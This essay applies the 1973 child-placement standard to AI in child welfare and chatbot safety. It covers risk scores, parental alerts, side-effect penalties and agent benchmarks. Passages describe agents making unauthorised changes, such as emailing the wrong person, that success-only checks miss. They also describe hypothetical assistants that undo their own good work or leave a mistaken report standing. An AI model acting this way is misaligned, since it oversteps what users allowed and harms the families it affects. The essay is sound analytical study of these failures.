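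If an official sends the girl to her uncle because she will need to know who she is, that is a claim about her welfare, and the official can look for evidence among adults who were raised by relatives and adults who were raised by long-term carers outside the family. If the reason is that the community needs its children, the official is asking her to give something up for other people, and Goldstein was right that the official should admit this. The uncle could also start by visiting every week, which would give her a tie to her family before anyone had to decide whether she should live with him.

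## What does the standard imply for how far an AI should intervene?

Before a court can compare a child's possible homes, a social worker has to decide whether to investigate the family. American child protection agencies receive about four million reports a year, and social workers have only minutes to make this decision. Some now see a computer-generated risk score while they decide, so AI already plays a part in the step that Goldstein, Freud and Solnit most wanted to restrict. Applying their standard to AI systems is an analogy, since their books are not about AI. Whether it holds depends on how these systems behave and on what they can do that a caseworker can't.

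### A risk score for social workers

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) reports a randomised trial in a large Colorado county. Teams of about five social workers met on weekday mornings to discuss new reports of abuse and neglect, and sent an investigator in about 30 percent of cases. For a randomly chosen group of households, the team could also see a score from 1 to 20 for each child. The score was based on a model's estimate of the chance that the agency would place the child in foster care within two years, which ranged from under 0.5 percent at a score of 1 to 48 percent at 20. The model relied mostly on the household's past dealings with child protection, and did not use race or the content of the new report.

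The trial began in November 2020, ran for 17 months and covered 4,681 children. Workers could ignore the score, but they wrote it down in at least 73 percent of the cases where they could see it. Grimon and Mills then searched hospital records across the state for signs of maltreatment. In the table, p is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the score had no effect.

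| Outcome | Change when workers could see the score | p |
|---|---|---|
| Combined index of six kinds of hospital visit | 0.05 standard deviations lower | 0.046 |
| Admissions with an injury | 21% fewer | 0.068 |
| Visits related to drugs or alcohol | 44% fewer | 0.063 |
| Visits with a diagnosis of maltreatment | 16% fewer | 0.585 |
| Children in the worst 1 percent on the index | 60% fewer | 0.004 |

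These results are encouraging but not conclusive. Grimon and Mills chose the six kinds of visit before the trial, but not the method of combining them or the comparison of the worst 1 percent. The most direct measure, a doctor's diagnosis of maltreatment, was too rare to show much either way.

The agency got these results by visiting more of the children who were being harmed and fewer of those in good health. It did not investigate more families overall or more of the children with high scores. The teams' notes suggest that the score summed up a family's history, so they could spend more of the discussion on what had changed at home. Simulations by Grimon and Mills indicate that following the score automatically would have produced worse results than letting workers use it as they saw fit.

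The score predicts what the agency will do to a child, not whether a visit would help her. Of the children with the highest score, 30 percent had already been investigated in the previous year, so another investigation might have added little. A social worker can take this into account. Under the least detrimental alternative standard, the decision rests entirely on comparing acting with not acting, and a risk score provides only part of the information needed about one of those options.

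Critics feared that such tools would widen racial and social gaps. When workers could not see the score, the harm index was higher for Black, Hispanic, female and low-income children than for others. These gaps were an estimated 50 to 80 percent smaller when workers could see it, though the reductions were not statistically significant. The score also seemed to protect some families from needless investigation. Among children with below-median scores, Black children were 60 percentage points more likely than others to face an investigation when workers could not see the score, and about equally likely when they could. But the trial included only 170 Black children, so the size of this effect is very uncertain.

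### Agencies that gave up their tools

Other places had worse experiences. Saxena and Guha (2023), in *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare*, cite a 2021 survey in which 26 American states had considered predictive tools for child welfare and 11 were using them. By then, Los Angeles County and Illinois had shut down their programmes, and Oregon followed in June 2022, amid evidence of poor results and racial bias.

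Saxena and Guha observed a child welfare agency for two years and found that faulty tools damaged the way decisions were made, whatever the outcome for a particular family. Caseworkers had to collect information for the algorithms and do extra work to repair the disruption when the results were unreliable. One simple tool did lead to better outcomes, but only after the agency had invested heavily in using it properly.

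Saxena and Guha summarise research which found that the best-known tool, in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave racially biased recommendations, and that workers reduced the bias by overriding them. Another study of the same tool criticised its designers for combining scores at the household level, which made people "risky by association". The Colorado tool also gave the most prominence to the highest score in the household, so a toddler could look endangered because of her teenage brother's record.

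An ethnography can show how a tool changes people's work, but not how many injuries it prevents. The Colorado trial measured injuries, but only in one fairly prosperous county whose workers had training and knew what the score left out. As with foster care in Michigan and Illinois, the tool's effect seems to depend as much on the local system as on the tool itself.

Any model trained on past removals can reproduce the mistakes of the officials who ordered them. If officials were too quick to remove the children of poor parents, the model will rate similar children as high risk, and its scores will look accurate whenever officials repeat the mistake.

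### When a chatbot alerts a parent

In these agencies, a person still makes the decision after seeing a score. Chatbot companies also have people review most alerts, but software selects which conversations those people see.

In September 2025, OpenAI introduced alerts for parents who had linked their ChatGPT account to a teenager's. The company said in *Introducing parental controls* (2025) that it would rather raise some false alarms than stay silent. It was also working out when to call emergency services if a life was in danger and it could not reach a parent.

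Under the current rules in OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*, a parent may get an alert if trained reviewers find a serious concern about self-harm or signs of disordered eating, or if OpenAI deactivates the teenager's account over conversations about violence. The alert describes the type of concern but doesn't include the conversation. Either the parent or the teenager can unlink their accounts at any time, and the parent finds out if the teenager does.

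Meta set a lower threshold in July 2026. According to Meta's *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress in Conversations* (2026), an AI system picks out chats that suggest a risk of suicide or self-harm, and a person checks each one. Meta alerts the parent even if the teenager's intention is ambiguous. It was also building a way to contact emergency services about users of any age who seemed in imminent danger. Bell (2026) reported in *Meta will now alert parents if teens 'repeatedly' search for self-harm content* that Meta extended Instagram's existing alerts about these searches to Facebook in October.

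Lawmakers are moving in the same direction. *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) reports that twelve American states have passed laws on companion chatbots. Common themes include protocols for users in crisis and safeguards for minors. Nine of the laws take effect only in 2027.

An alert is useful only if the company sends it. Common Sense Media, an American group that reviews media and technology for families, tested the version of ChatGPT for teenagers after its launch in August 2026. According to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen newly linked accounts, and no parent got an alert. Only accounts with weeks of such conversations triggered alerts. ChatGPT also failed to refer users to crisis support in more than a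 quarter of the cases where it should have.

Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) reports that OpenAI disputed the findings and defended its account-linking process. OpenAI's help page says alerts may take a few hours to start after linking, which could explain some of the missing alerts if the testers began at once. A real teenager might also link an account on a bad night and start talking immediately.

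### The account OpenAI did not report

In June 2025 OpenAI banned the account of a person who later carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Its software had flagged the account, and staff considered telling the police. OpenAI told the Canadian government in a letter that it had not found the "credible and imminent planning" that its rules required for a referral. DW reports that Sam Altman, the chief executive, later apologised for not alerting the police. OpenAI has since promised to report credible threats even if the user names no target or time, according to Engadget's *OpenAI will notify authorities of credible threats*.

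Nobody knows whether a report would have prevented the attack, but the case shows that deciding to leave someone alone can be part of a disaster.

The standard does not show how low the threshold for intervening should be, because a lower threshold also catches many harmless people. Suppose ten of a company's ten million users are planning an attack, and its software flags nine of them along with one in every thousand of the other users. The software would flag about 10,000 accounts, and only about one in 1,100 of those would belong to an attacker. Reviewers could dismiss most of the others, but if they referred every doubtful case to the police, the police would question many people who had only been angry or writing a story.

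### Teaching an AI to leave things alone

Researchers had worried about AI systems that interfere too much long before chatbots could alert anyone. An AI system trained only to complete a task has no reason to care about anything the task description leaves out. From about 2017, researchers proposed subtracting a penalty for side effects:

score = success at the task − (weight × change to the world)

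Someone has to decide how to measure the change and what baseline to measure it against. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes two well-known measures. Relative reachability, which Victoria Krakovna and colleagues developed, penalises an action if it leaves the system less able to reach certain states of the world, so it penalises breaking a vase more than moving it. Alexander Turner and colleagues' attainable utility preservation penalises any large change, for better or worse, in how well the system could pursue a range of other goals.

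The difference would matter in a family. A system that quietly gained access to a household's messages and cameras would break nothing, and relative reachability might not penalise it at all. But the system would be much better able to pursue almost any goal involving the family, and attainable utility preservation is designed to detect that gain in ability. This is an inference from the two definitions, and no one has tested it in homes.

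*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) explains that these methods typically measure change from a baseline, often the world in which the system does nothing. Each of the usual baselines can cause problems.

| Baseline | How it fails | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The world as it was at the start | The system is penalised for changes that other people make, so it has a reason to prevent them | A household assistant discourages a teenager from making new friends |
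| The world as it would be if the system had never acted | The system has a reason to undo its own good work | An assistant persuades a landlord to cancel an eviction, gets credit for the task, then helps the landlord evict the family after all |
| The world as it would be if the system did nothing from now on | The system has no reason to stop harm that it has already set in motion | An assistant reports a mother to the authorities by mistake and leaves the report standing, because withdrawing it would count as a new change |

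The last failure resembles Goldstein's treatment of wrongful removals. If every decision starts from the present situation, nobody has a reason to correct earlier wrongs. Goldstein accepted this for the sake of a child who had formed new ties, but that reason doesn't apply to a mistaken report on a computer.

*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* also mentions a baseline that Kosoy proposed in 2021, the expected result if the system handed every decision to a human. For a system that helps with a child, that human could be the parent. The system would then have to show that it did better than the parent would alone, which is close to Goldstein's burden of proof. This baseline would work poorly if the parent were the source of the danger.

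More recent work focuses on agents, AI systems that act on their own through email, calendars and other software. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* builds on Turner's method but adjusts the weight of the penalty as the system runs, which gives a formal guarantee about how often the system breaks its limits. This controls how cautious the system is, but people still have to choose what counts as a violation.

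Other researchers looked only for changes the user had not authorised, rather than measuring all change. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 leading language models on 201 office tasks, such as sending emails and updating calendars. The model did something unauthorised, such as contacting the wrong person, in 15.2 percent of all runs and in 38.8 percent of runs where the request was ambiguous. Of the runs that achieved the user's goal, 12.8 percent included an unauthorised change, which a user who checked only whether the job was done would have missed.

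Penalties can also make a system less useful. In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), AI agents working for different teams could do one another favours, some of which risked damaging an absent team's work. A penalty for such damage cut the share of risky favours that were harmful from 43.9 to 24.1 percent, but agents also granted fewer favours overall, down from 77.5 to 70.5 percent. Telling the agents which errors their earlier actions had caused seemed instead to let them keep helping and choose safer ways to do it.

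### Can a formula define harm?

A side-effect penalty counts a large improvement and a large injury as equally big changes, but a definition of harm has to distinguish them. The simplest formal version of the philosophers' comparison measures the harm an action does to someone as how much worse off it leaves them than a default action would have. If they are no worse off, the harm is zero.

Suppose that 100 teenagers are in distress and that 50 of them would be safe without any help. If a chatbot directed all 100 to a helpline, another 30 would be safe. If it alerted all their parents instead, 40 of the 50 in danger would be safe, but 10 of the others would be put at risk, perhaps because their parents are violent. Either way, 80 end up safe. A system that compared only the totals would rate the two options equally, but one that counted harm separately would choose the helpline, because by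 the formula the helpline harms nobody and the alerts harm 10.

The company would never observe those 10 directly, because its records would show 80 safe teenagers under either policy. It would need a causal model or a good experiment to estimate which teenagers an alert had made worse off.

The answer also depends on the default. If alerting parents is already normal practice, the company could make that the default action. Sending everyone to the helpline instead would then harm at least 10 teenagers, because alerts would have protected 40 of those in danger and the helpline reaches only 30. As in child placement, a rule that counts only losses gives great power to whoever chooses the default.

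*Beneficent Intelligence* (London and Heidari, 2023) considers each sphere of a person's life separately instead of measuring the whole life on one scale. A person turns resources into "functionings", things they can do or be, such as being safely housed or having friends. The full set of functionings within reach is the person's freedom. Everyone has a claim to a minimum in each sphere, and a system assists people only if it helps them pursue plans of their own. On this view, a chatbot could make a girl safer and still wrong her by closing off options that she had reason to value. The model cannot score individual messages, though, and London and Heidari do not intend developers to automate it.

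Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) argue in *Positive Alignment* that avoiding harm is too modest a goal, because it can leave an AI system merely "not-unsafe" without making it good for anyone. They want AI to help people flourish, but warn that this could turn into paternalism, so they want users to choose the goals. That safeguard is harder to apply when a fourteen-year-old and their parents want different things.

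### The least drastic step

Developers have also stated the idea in plain language. In its January 2026 constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic prefers that a model with concerns raise them or decline to continue rather than take drastic action on its own. It also treats failing to help as a real downside. In its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, OpenAI asks them to keep side effects small, favour reversible steps, and check with the user if the right balance is unclear.

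This guidance is similar to the least intrusive measure that Goldstein, Freud and Solnit wanted, and it has a similar problem, because the least drastic step is not always the least harmful. If a boy tells a chatbot that he has taken an overdose, urging him to call an ambulance is more drastic than asking him to talk to someone he trusts, but it is much safer for him.

### What carries over from child placement

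The comparison between courts and AI systems is an inference, since none of these developers presents its policy as an application of the 1973 standard. The part of the standard that transfers most easily is considering the effects of the intervention itself. An alert may bring help, but it may also teach a girl never to mention her feelings to a chatbot again, or lead the parent she was complaining about to punish her. Meta's announcement and OpenAI's help page do not explain what reviewers should do if the parent is the cause of the distress. A company that followed the standard would need a plan for that case, such as offering another trusted adult as the contact.

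The standard also compares only options that exist. A chatbot cannot provide a calm, attentive mother, so the choice may be limited to a helpline, a father who shouts, or no one. The 1973 definition covers the procedure as well as the placement, so an immediate alert and the same alert arriving the next afternoon are different options.

Goldstein's distrust of long forecasts rested on a claim about evidence, and better evidence can change it. In Colorado, children with the highest risk score had an estimated 48 percent chance of entering foster care within two years, so a prediction that any one of them would enter care would be wrong slightly more often than right. But the scores were still informative, because children with higher ones went on to suffer more harm. A developer should have to prove that the system can predict the effect of intervening, because the decision depends on that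 effect.

Leaving the existing carers in charge is a sensible default for an AI system too. OpenAI's alerts do this in one respect: the parent learns that something may be wrong and decides what to do. But a teenager can link to only one parent or guardian at a time. After a divorce, the mother might get every warning and the father none unless she told him. The setting gives one parent control over information, much as the 1973 rule gave the custodial parent control over visits, though few families would think of it as a custody decision.

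Besharov criticised the 1979 scheme for using the same threshold for counselling as for ending parents' rights. An AI system can also avoid this fault by requiring more evidence for steps that are likely to do more harm. A chatbot can mention a helpline on slight evidence, alert a parent on stronger evidence and call the police only when the danger is grave.

### An outsider that is neither crude nor slow

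Solnit's complaint that the state is too crude to replace a parent does not apply well to AI. An AI system could give thousands of children individual attention at any hour and recall what each had told it months earlier. It might detect a change in a child's mood before the parents did. If the case against intervention is only that outsiders are clumsy, that case weakens as the technology improves.

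Today's systems are still clumsy in some ways, as the missed alerts and unauthorised emails show. Better performance would not remove a danger they share with the state. Goldstein feared the "massive error" of a general policy, and a widely used AI system is in effect a general policy. A bad caseworker harms the families on one list, but a flaw in a popular chatbot can affect millions of conversations on the same day.

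The privacy argument applies even if the system makes no mistakes, because Goldstein, Freud and Solnit valued a family's freedom from official scrutiny for its own sake. A system usually needs to observe a lot to predict well, so better forecasts may require more intrusion. The 1979 limits apply almost directly to a state agency, which should not watch every home to find the few where a child is in danger. A company is in a different position, because it can't remove a child and the teenager can stop using its product. But a family that objects to a company's alert has no judge to hear the complaint.

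Goldstein treated privacy as a right that parent and child hold together against the state. But when a boy tells a chatbot something he has kept from his mother, the privacy is his, and it applies against her too. A short alert without a transcript is a reasonable compromise, because she learns that he needs help without seeing everything he said.

Staying silent is not necessarily safe for the child. If a system's penalty is measured against a baseline of doing nothing, silence always gets a penalty of zero, whatever happens to her afterwards. The penalty is zero by definition, so it would be a mistake to treat it as evidence that she is safe. A developer can avoid this mistake by estimating the results of silence like those of any other option.

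That requires information about the people nobody helped. Grimon and Mills had it because the hospital records covered children the agency had decided not to visit. A chatbot company will hear from parents who received a false alarm, but it may never learn what happened to a teenager whose messages it let pass. If it adjusts its threshold in response to complaints, it will become too reluctant to act.
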